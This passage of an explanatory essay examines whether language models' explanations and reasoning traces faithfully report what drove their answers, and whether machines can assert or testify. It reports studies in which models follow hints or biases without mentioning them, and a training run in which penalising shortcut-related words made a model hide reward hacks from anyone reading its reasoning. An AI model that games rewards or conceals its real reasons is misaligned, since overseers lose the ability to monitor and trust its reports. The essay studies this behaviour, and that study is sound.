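*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about whether a man called Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, did so to be helpful or to take the credit. Suppose a model answers that he wanted to be helpful. The researchers then ask again in a new conversation, adding one word to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model answers that he wanted the credit. Since that word is the only difference between the questions, it influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it, perhaps by saying that secrecy suggests a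 selfish motive. An explanation that says only that people often finish a colleague's work to get the credit leaves out what changed the answer.

An inserted word can also have no influence. If Jordan "quietly" stayed late and the model still answers that he wanted to be helpful, the explanation should not cite "quietly" as a reason. Each trial therefore falls into one of four groups. The counts in this table are invented:

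| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 60 | 40 |
| Word did not change the answer | 20 | 80 |

Siegel and colleagues measure faithfulness by the correlation between influence and mention. If the four counts are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

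Here ad − bc is 60 × 80 − 40 × 20 = 4,000, and the square root of 100 × 100 × 80 × 120 is about 9,798, so φ is about 0.41. It would be 1 if the model mentioned the word exactly when the word had an influence, and about 0 if the mentions were unrelated to that influence.

An earlier test used only the top row and would give this model 60 per cent. Siegel and colleagues object that a model could score 100 per cent on that test by copying the whole question into every explanation, even though readers would learn nothing about what had affected its answer. Copying wouldn't produce a high correlation, because the model would mention the harmless words just as often as the others.

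The correlation has its own weakness, because it depends on how often the inserted words matter. Suppose the model still mentions 60 per cent of the influential words and 20 per cent of the others, but only 100 of the 2,000 words are influential. The counts become 60, 40, 380 and 1,520, and φ falls to about 0.21, although the model's explanations are as good as before. Cheah and colleagues avoid this by using equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions.

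A seemingly irrelevant word can change a language model's answer. Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while somebody entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model gave a probability of 99.8 per cent to the answer that this was uncertain. When the researchers added the word "greyish" before "building", it gave 93.8 per cent to the answer that the man was outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, which was also true in the original description.

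Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests like this measure faithfulness at all. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and the same model may answer the same question differently on another run. If almost any edit would have changed the answer, it is odd to call "greyish" the reason for it. An experimenter can deal with part of this by repeating each question and inserting other words in the same place. But an answer that changes when a comma is removed is itself a problem for the explanation. Sweeping the ground can't fully explain the model's answer if the model was unsure a moment earlier with the same fact in its input.

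### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Miles Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples. In one version they rearranged the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A), and the models chose (A) more often. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Normally, the model wrote that the eighteen is the 18-yard box on a football pitch, so the sentence made sense. With the rearranged examples, it wrote that the phrase was not common in football and chose "implausible". The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

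Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to exam questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer presented as leaked. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

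In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. These percentages come only from the top row of the table, so they don't show whether a model also cites hints that made no difference.

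People who use a model often see its answer but not its trace. Young's second study examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. He searched the trace and the answer in each case for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

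About two thirds of the answers showed no sign of the hint. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. Young suggests that training is responsible. A model rewarded only for its final answers may learn to leave out of them anything that would look suspicious, but keep it in the trace, where it helps with the reasoning.

However, a hint can appear in a trace without being given as a reason for the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a word such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in about 98 per cent of cases, but another model judged that only 53.9 per cent of the traces acknowledged the professor's influence. Most of that gap probably comes from the scoring, because a trace can pass the word search without acknowledging that the professor's opinion decided the answer. For example, it might contain "the professor thinks it's B,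 but let me work it out", followed by a bad argument for B.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers. The researchers changed one detail of an application at a time and looked for details that shifted the decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had changed. The effect is small, so chance may explain many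 of the individual reversals, but it can't easily explain the overall difference. A reader of any single explanation would not suspect that difference.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also uses no hints. It reports that models gave the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models also did this, but less often than others.

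Larger models do better on some of these tests. Across 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with size and ability on every measure they used. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would reverse their own verdict, then gave them the edited text to judge. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify its main reasons first made its edits more convincing to a human reader, because they resembled the evidence that people had marked as important. But these edits were less likely to reverse the verdict, so they were less accurate as explanations of the model.

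### Rewarding disclosure and punishing it

Cheah and colleagues tried to train faithfulness directly in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted single words into some questions, as with Jordan, and added hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to others. They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On the hints, the correlation between these yes-or-no answers and the real influence rose from 0.036 to 0.664 for Llama and from 0.032 to 0.607 for Qwen. But when the researchers then asked for explanations of their decisions, the models seldom named the hint or word and often wrote something generic.

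A different kind of training rewarded the models for explanations that either mentioned an influential insertion or left out a harmless one. Correlations between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen on hints, and to 0.536 and 0.404 on single words. The paper gives the same two figures for hints under both kinds of training, which may be a copying error, but the single-word results also show a large gain. If there are equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions and errors are spread evenly, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanation correctly mentions or omits the insertion about 83 per cent of the time.

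The skill carried over to new sets of questions, where the best score was 0.691, but mostly not from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama trained on single words scored only 0.178 on hints. The trained explanations were also shorter, particularly when they mentioned no insertion, since saying less reduces the risk of naming an insertion that had no influence. Cheah and colleagues identified the influential insertions only once, before training, and kept using those labels. They acknowledge that part of the gain may have come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old labels.

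The models that could detect an influence without disclosing it bear on the question of belief because they may have had information about their own decisions that never reached their explanations, much as a probe can find information that a model does not use. But they may have had no special access to their decisions, since another model trained on the same labels might learn equally well that Llama tends to follow teachers. To show that Llama has such access, the researchers would have to show that it predicts its own decisions better than the other model does.

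Google accidentally did the opposite kind of training in one small run, which was not part of any product. Models in training often find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In this run, a penalty for such shortcuts also took account of the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent over the run.

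If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have concluded that its behaviour was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

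One experiment rewarded models for mentioning shortcuts and the other rewarded them for leaving shortcuts out, and in both the explanations followed the reward. An explanation that mentions no shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the model used none, unless one also knows how the company trained the model. Even Cheah's method, if it became standard, would make the correlation between what influences a model's answer and what its explanation mentions less useful as a test, because models would have been trained for that test.

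### Reporting a planted thought

To check a model's reports about its inner states, researchers need to know what those states are, and one way to know is to create them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers record the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, and add it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. They usually ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models, noticed and named the concept about a fifth of the time. The paper concludes that models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness.

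A strong injection of the concept "bread" makes a model write about bread, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore counts an answer only if the model reports noticing a thought before or while naming the concept. An answer that reports a thought about an unrelated concept fails.

In another experiment, the model had to do something closer to explaining a choice. The researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's own reply, so that it appeared to have answered a remark about a crooked painting with "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to write that. It normally said the word was a mistake. But if they had also planted the concept of bread in its internal activity from before the word appeared, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model was apparently checking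 the word against its earlier inner state, a kind of access that Herrewijnen and colleagues say models lack. It was still wrong about what had happened, and its made-up reason did not reveal the error.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) suggests that models may register more than their answers show. It counts a report as introspection only if the inner state causes the report and outsiders could not get the same information without special access. Ordinary tests did not reveal the signal of an earlier injection, but the researchers could recover up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, about enough to cut a list of equally likely concepts to a third of its length. Like Llama after its yes-or-no training, these models contained information about themselves that their ordinary answers did not show.

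These findings don't yet help much with Ana's question. A model that can sometimes tell that someone has planted the concept of bread in its internal activity may still be unable to say whether the allergy or her daughter's remark led to its advice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that it is unclear how the results apply to natural conditions.

### Robots that write before they move

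Some robot controllers write out their reasoning before each movement, which is supposed to let people see what the robot is about to do and correct it. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the movements depend on this reasoning. They used DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm, on ten tabletop tasks such as turning on a stove. They replaced one object's name with another throughout the instruction, the reasoning, or both. When the instruction was to turn on the stove but "cream cheese box" replaced "stove" throughout the reasoning, the arm lifted the cream cheese.

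Corrupting only the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points. Corrupting the instruction and letting the robot reason from it lowered the rate by about 86 points. When the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but supplied the reasoning that the robot would have written from the correct one, the rate recovered 47.8 of those 86 points. The reasoning is therefore considerably causally faithful, at least in tasks like these, where the camera image doesn't reveal the goal. The instruction also affects the movements other than through the reasoning, because wrong instructions still lowered the success rate a lot when the reasoning was right.

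Evidence from driving is less encouraging. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that generates a description of the scene and a justification for its manoeuvre before steering. One version had extra training that rewarded it for driving more like an expert. For 200 scenes, a person judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether it matched the camera images. The extra training often improved the steering even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. This suggests the steering doesn't depend very closely on the reasoning, though Foutter and colleagues call the pattern inconclusive.

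They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check each step against others, for example whether the description matches the camera image and whether the path fits the justification. The driving model was rewarded for passing these checks. The resulting planner responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model when the researchers edited rare hazards into or out of a scene. Foutter and colleagues point out that passing such checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A driving model could generate a consistent explanation for changing lanes and still choose its path by a process that doesn't depend on that explanation.

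Unlike a chatbot, a robot can also write a sensible plan but move in a way that doesn't carry it out. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this mismatch the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap. Ana's robot might write that it will take the tablet away, but then pick up the glass beside it instead. The plan could still accurately report what the robot was trying to do, with the fault in its arm.

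### People who misreport their reasons

Long before language models existed, psychologists found that people can give the wrong reasons for their own choices. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

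In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then named products in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the categories, such word pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students who explained their choice usually said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

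Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, as an observer would. In support, they reported that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as the participants did, including the wrong ones. If that is right, part of what people say about their own reasons comes from general knowledge about people, and language models have a lot of that knowledge.

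Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University produced a more dramatic effect, which they named choice blindness. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but for three pairs he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked was not wearing any.

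The effect extends to opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a survey on moral questions, using a clipboard that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had already rated. When the experimenter asked them to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first marked. Giving such reasons can also change what people prefer. In a later experiment with faces, people became more likely to prefer a face they had first rejected but wrongly thought they had chosen.

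These human explanations closely resemble those of the language models. The explanation that cited the earrings and the invented reason for "bread" both justified a choice that somebody else had inserted. The shoppers' explanations left out the position of the stockings, much as those of Turpin's models left out the position of the right answers.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Making up reasons doesn't rule out having beliefs, in a machine or a person, since the human experiments show that people make up reasons and people do have beliefs. It doesn't rule out believing things for reasons either. The students' mistake about Tide shows only that they can be wrong about what moved them on a given occasion.

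This reply removes an objection but gives no evidence that the machine believes anything. The robot with a table of canned justifications also misreports its reasons, and nobody would count that as evidence of belief. When people confabulate, their other behaviour still shows that they have beliefs. The man with the photograph, for example, believes that the face has earrings and falsely believes that he chose it. Evidence that a machine has beliefs has to come from how it uses and revises the information it holds, as in the experiments with implanted facts. An unfaithful explanation does little to strengthen or weaken that case.

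The experimenters also chose situations where people had little basis for choosing. Four identical pairs of stockings give no good reason to prefer one, and although position can cause a choice, nobody would accept it as grounds for a judgement about quality. A nurse who takes away Ana's amoxicillin will normally cite the allergy, and would normally have acted differently if Ana's chart had shown no allergy. A professor's opinion or a leaked answer is much more like the chart than the position of the stockings, because it is evidence about the right answer. A model that follows such a hint and presents the answer as its own working has omitted something it could have given as a reason. People do this too, so a fair comparison would give them the same exam questions and hints, and count how often they acknowledge using the hints.

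Even if people turned out to do no better, a model's explanations would still not be as informative as a person's, because models vary so much in how often they name what influenced them. Young's models differed by 50 percentage points, and Google's silent shortcuts more than tripled within a single training run. A manufacturer's update can change how Ana's robot explains itself overnight and make the same change in every robot that receives it, whereas nurses' habits of self-explanation are unlikely to change that much overnight or in the same way across the country.

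## Taking a machine's word

Ana can't look inside her robot, but she still has to decide about the tablet. When she leaves it in the drawer because the robot told her to, she might be taking the robot's word, as she would a nurse's, or using its output as she would a thermometer's reading. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls a speaker relied on in the first way an informant, as opposed to a mere source of information. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which applies this distinction to AI, points out that nobody challenges a thermometer's readings or wonders whether it is sincere. People do challenge informants, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive, and they often treat chatbots the same way. But people also get angry at printers, so how they treat a machine doesn't settle whether it is an informant.

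### What a speaker adds to the evidence

According to Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, a nurse can take responsibility for Ana's believing her, which no thermometer can do. If the nurse turns pale when she sees the tablet, Ana may infer that the nurse thinks it is dangerous, but she has to judge for herself how much weight to give that opinion. If the nurse instead says "don't take it, you're allergic", she takes on that responsibility. Ana can ask her what she means or how she knows, and the nurse owes her an answer.

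On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker's words are a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for them. *Getting Told and Being Believed* argues that telling somebody something therefore gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. In a passage quoted in *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, Moran contrasts a photograph with a sketch. A photograph of Ana's rash is evidence of the rash even if somebody pressed the button by accident. A sketch of it gives a doctor a reason to believe in the rash only if the person who drew it meant to show what was there.

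Moran also uses the example of an apology. A man's face may show his remorse more reliably than anything he could say, yet the person he hurt may still want him to say he is sorry, because by saying so he owns up to the remorse. Moran also argues that if telling people things were only a way of letting them see one's beliefs, a liar could protest that he had only supplied evidence and left his listeners to draw their own conclusions.

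The rival view is that a person's word is evidence like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says he has a new puppy. He is usually right about such things, so he probably has one. Philosophers called reductionists hold that a listener always needs reasons of this sort, and that those reasons must not rest on what other people say. On this view, Ana uses the nurse's word much as she uses the thermometer's reading, though the nurse's reliability is harder to check.

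Someone who holds this view can accept Moran's point about apologies and still count an assurance as evidence, since people are less willing to vouch for what they haven't checked. Ana would have little reason to believe a nurse who is usually wrong, however willing the nurse was to answer for her assurance. So the evidence view seems the better guide to whether Ana should believe the warning, while Moran's view seems the better guide to what she may demand from the nurse if the warning turns out to be false.

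Non-reductionists think that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have some reason to doubt it. This view fits the way a traveller in a new country accepts directions to her hotel from a stranger. The view fits less well with an example from the American philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which aliens from another planet drop a notebook written in what looks like English. According to the notebook, tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be odd to believe it.

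The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued that we have a right to believe others because people naturally tend to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. His argument depends on human nature, so it doesn't support trusting a machine. A new robot is more like a notebook than a stranger. Even a non-reductionist, who thinks we can believe people without first checking their record, could reasonably want to know how often robots of this model have been right before relying on one.

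### Passing on what one does not believe

Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a creationist teacher who thinks the theory of evolution is false but considers it her duty to teach it and has studied it carefully from good books. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this from Stella, although Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it. On Lackey's account, learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable. If Lackey is right, Ana could learn about her allergy from the robot before anyone has settled whether the robot believes she has it.

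Some philosophers reply that only the first speaker in the chain needs to know the fact, and must not have learned it from anyone else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. Stella's pupils pass this test, because the biologists behind her books presumably know that humans evolved. Lackey and others have argued against this weaker requirement too.

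Ana's doctor knows that she is allergic to penicillin, and chemists know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so both facts meet the requirement and could reach her through the robot as knowledge. But the robot put the two facts together, and nobody earlier in either chain had considered this tablet. If the requirement is right, Ana can't know on the robot's word alone that she shouldn't take the tablet, but she can know it if the robot tells her the two facts and she draws the conclusion herself.

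People can also assert things they doubt without deceiving anyone. Moran describes a student in an oral exam who explains the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures did, playing down slavery, although he finds that account unconvincing. The examiner wants to know whether he understood the lectures, and neither of them is concerned with what he believes.

These cases count against a common argument that machines cannot testify. *Can Conversational AIs Testify?* (Faria, 2024) describes the orthodox view, on which a chatbot is at most an instrument like a thermometer. The main argument for this view starts from the premise that anyone who testifies to something must believe it. Stella doesn't believe what she teaches, so that premise looks false, yet Faria lists Lackey among the view's defenders. Lackey can consistently reject the premise and hold the orthodox view, because Stella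 has other beliefs, understands what she is saying and has decided to say it. Her case shows that a source need not believe the particular thing it says, but a source with no beliefs at all might still be unable to testify.

### Whether a machine can assert anything

To assert something is to put it forward as true. A person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has spoken a true sentence without asserting it. If a robot's sentences are all like this, it can't give Ana its word, no matter how often they are true.

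*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. A language model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement, because its function is to produce likely text. Further training for correctness may give the model's output a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the model still fails the second requirement.

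Butlin and Viebahn's idea of a sanction requires more than correction. As Williams and Bayne (2024) describe it in *Chatting with Bots*, listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds, but nobody would say that they had punished it or that it had asserted a temperature. User ratings adjust a chatbot in a similar way. Butlin and Viebahn think a machine would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

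Reto Gubelmann also concludes that language models cannot perform speech acts, at least for now. Williams and Bayne cite him for the point that the models have no interests of their own, and for the objection that asserting requires an intention to say something, which the models cannot form. For example, ants that happen to trace a true sentence in the sand have asserted nothing, because they weren't trying to say anything.

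Williams and Bayne think the objections are serious but also find it unsatisfactory to treat chatbots like the ants. People complain when a chatbot invents a fact in answer to a question, but not when it invents one in a story they asked for, so they already distinguish output that presents something as true from output that doesn't. Unlike thermometers, chatbots also defend and explain their statements, and withdraw them when challenged.

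Williams and Bayne's solution is that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who is asked what she did today says "zoo!". She may only partly understand the word, and she has little idea what her listener knows or what standards adults apply to statements. It seems wrong to say either that she has fully asserted that she went to the zoo or that she has asserted nothing. They call what she does proto-assertion, and they place chatbots in the same category for different reasons. A chatbot may understand many words better than a toddler does, and experiments with probes suggest that it has states somewhat like beliefs.

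Williams and Bayne don't think the recalibrating thermometer can assert, even though it meets two of the three conditions for sanctions. They argue that it lacks almost everything else, including the ability to explain a reading, switch from reporting to storytelling, or understand its output. They suggest that if engineers added these abilities one by one, it would become less obvious that the device could not assert.

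This seems a fair description of chatbots, but it doesn't give Ana an assurance. Parents may believe a toddler who says "zoo!" because they know where she has been, but they don't hold her responsible for whether it's true, and they wouldn't let her vouch for a medicine. Ana could likewise treat the robot's proto-assertions as useful evidence, but she would have nobody to hold responsible for their truth.

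The philosopher Ori Freiman would reserve the term "testimony" for people and call a belief Ana forms from the robot's answer a technology-based belief. Unlike a thermometer reading, the answer is a sentence whose content she can examine and question. But it isn't testimony, because the robot has no intentions and cannot bear responsibility. Freiman's label is accurate, but it doesn't tell Ana when such a belief is justified. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) is more specific. It argues that a language model inherits the products of people's testimony but not a testifier's standing. On its account, even those products support the model's answers only if the corrections people made to them survive both the selection of the training text and the training itself.

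### Who answers for a false statement

If the robot gives Ana bad advice and can't answer for it, perhaps somebody else can. Philip Nickel compares talking machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking at the shop, but the request is her father's and he is responsible for it. Nickel concludes that for machines, the final responsibility lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

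The comparison works best for a recorded announcement such as "mind the gap", which somebody chose and approved. Freiman points out that nobody chooses the words of an advanced chatbot. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a case where responsibility is clearer, because a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines implicitly endorses whatever the system produces. Ana's hospital could endorse everything the robot says about medicines in the same way.

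Butlin and Viebahn object that this still wouldn't make the robot a spokesman. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a channel for that person's assertion. A spokesman who chooses his own words makes assertions about what his employer thinks, so he needs the same abilities as any other speaker. The robot composes its own sentences, so it is more than a channel, but it can't be a spokesman either if it can't make assertions.

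The objection still allows somebody to be responsible, because people can answer for a device without having made every statement it produces. A manufacturer can guarantee that its thermometers are accurate to a tenth of a degree without asserting that Ana's temperature is 38.2. Similarly, a hospital could promise Ana that the robot's advice on medicines is sound and that the hospital will answer for mistakes. She would then have an assurance in Moran's sense, but from the hospital and about the robot. The promise would cover the robot's warning about the tablet just as the manufacturer's guarantee covers a thermometer reading. If nobody has made such a promise, she may be in the last of Nickel's situations, with advice that sounds like a nurse's but no one who answers for it.

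### Moore's paradox

A speaker who can give an assurance should understand what giving one involves. In 1942 the English philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, and someone else could say the same about her without oddity, but she can't sensibly assert it herself. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining she presents herself as believing it, which she then denies. If she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, she hasn't presented herself as believing anything, and the absurdity disappears.

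In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues used the paradox to test eleven openly available language models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They wrote 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each. Moore's sentence added "but I don't believe that", a harmless one added "but that's okay", and a contradictory one added "but it isn't". They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and asked whether it made sense. Except for Haiku when it reasoned first, the models ranked the sentences as people do, accepting the harmless one most often, then Moore's, then the contradiction. Rewording Moore's sentence didn't generally make the models accept it more often, so they weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

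The researchers then moved Robin to a classroom, where a teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." As a check, they also had her say, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," which is as absurd in a classroom as anywhere else because "It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet.

| What Robin says in the classroom | Change in acceptance, with reasoning | Change in acceptance, without reasoning |
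|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read aloud | +53 points | +40 points |
| Harmless sentence, first half read aloud | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 points | +10 points |

The changes are between the classroom case and the case where Robin asserts the sentence herself. Most models therefore responded to whether she was asserting the sentence or reading it, not just to the classroom. That is good evidence that they can apply the distinction the paradox depends on.

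Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know how the models arrive at these judgements. A listener who reasons about the speaker asks what situation would have led her to say what she said. In symbols,

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here u is the sentence and s is a situation Robin might be in, including her beliefs and evidence. P(s) is how likely that situation was before she spoke, S(u | s) is how likely she would be to say the sentence in it, and L(s | u) is how likely the situation is once she has said it. If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, S is zero, so L is zero too, however likely the situation was before she spoke.

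The researchers asked each model for S and L separately, across 12 situations. In one, Robin has good evidence for something but a feeling stops her believing it. For example, she has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk but still expects the floor to give way. When asked what she would say, many of the models answered that she would go by her belief and say the skywalk was not safe. They ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when given that sentence and asked what situation she might be in, the same models included this one. Of the situations in which a model had ruled the sentence out, it later accepted 2–34 per cent as possible explanations for the sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning switched on, the range rose to 27–58 per cent.

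Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 reasoning traces to see what the models relied on instead. When a model had no context for Moore's sentence, on average 70 per cent of its traces went straight from a rule to rejecting the sentence. The rule was either that the sentence was a case of Moore's paradox or that a sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models usually found another reading of it, for example by treating the first half as a report of what was on the page. The models did not use Robin's evidence and beliefs in any trace to work out what she was entitled to assert. In the skywalk case, Haiku brought up the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although the context was meant to make it acceptable. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement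 on speakers.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The traces may not show what produced the answers, and Zheng and colleagues treat them only as suggestive. The mismatch between S and L is firmer evidence. But a person who hears a very strange sentence may also settle for the least strange explanation, even one she would have ruled out in advance, and the researchers didn't test people on their 12 situations.

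The experiment also concerned only Robin's commitments. A model might understand perfectly what she commits herself to when she asserts something, yet commit itself to nothing when it produces a sentence, just as a con man can understand promises very well. Passing the test would be a reason to think that Ana's robot knows what an assurance is, but it would not make the robot's warning an assurance.

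### Being told and being shown

Sometimes a listener doesn't need the speaker's assurance. Moran notes that someone who helps another person follow a proof makes a series of assertions but doesn't ask that person to take them on trust. The steps are supposed to be convincing in themselves, so it doesn't matter whether the guide believes them. Stella could take a class through a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers while privately doubting it, and her pupils would be no worse off.

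In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a computer checked the proof line by line.

People can run that check without deciding whether Claude believes the hypothesis, understands what a prime number is or can assert anything. The same lines would prove the hypothesis even if Claude had written them to deceive somebody. People do have to trust the checking program, which is an instrument like a thermometer, and somebody has to confirm that the final formula states the Riemann hypothesis.

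But anyone who hasn't run the check accepts the result because other people vouch for it. This is a familiar situation. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* observes that many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem but few have been through the proof. A result that anybody could check is still different from one that nobody can, because an independent group could easily expose a false certificate.

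People can check some everyday advice in the same way, especially when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. If the robot says that Ana's glasses are behind the cushion, she can look. If it says that three 500-milligram tablets a day come to 1,500 milligrams, she can work it out herself. She can compare the name it gives a tablet with the one on the packet, or call the pharmacy to confirm its closing time. In each case she relies on her own eyes, her arithmetic or another source, and the robot has only told her what to check.

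She can't check other kinds of advice before acting on them. She could find out whether amoxicillin harms her by swallowing the tablet, but that is the risk she wants to avoid. She can't repeat the trials that show how well a blood-pressure drug works. If the robot advises her to move in with her daughter, she can't calculate beforehand whether she would be happy there. For advice like this, she needs a source she has reason to rely on, either the robot or someone who will take responsibility for it.

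The warning about the tablet falls between the two. Ana can see for herself from the robot's reason that the conclusion follows if amoxicillin is a penicillin and she is allergic to penicillin. She can look up the first fact on the NHS website and ask the hospital to confirm the second, so she doesn't need the robot's word for either. Even so, she wouldn't have a proof, because new information can't undo a valid proof and a letter from an allergy clinic could undo the case against the tablet. Ana can't tell from the robot's reason whether her file contains such a letter.

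## What explanations do to people who take the advice

Ana has to decide about the tablet even if she can't check her file, and the robot's reason will probably influence her. Researchers usually call it appropriate reliance if she accepts the robot's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. They call accepting wrong advice overreliance.

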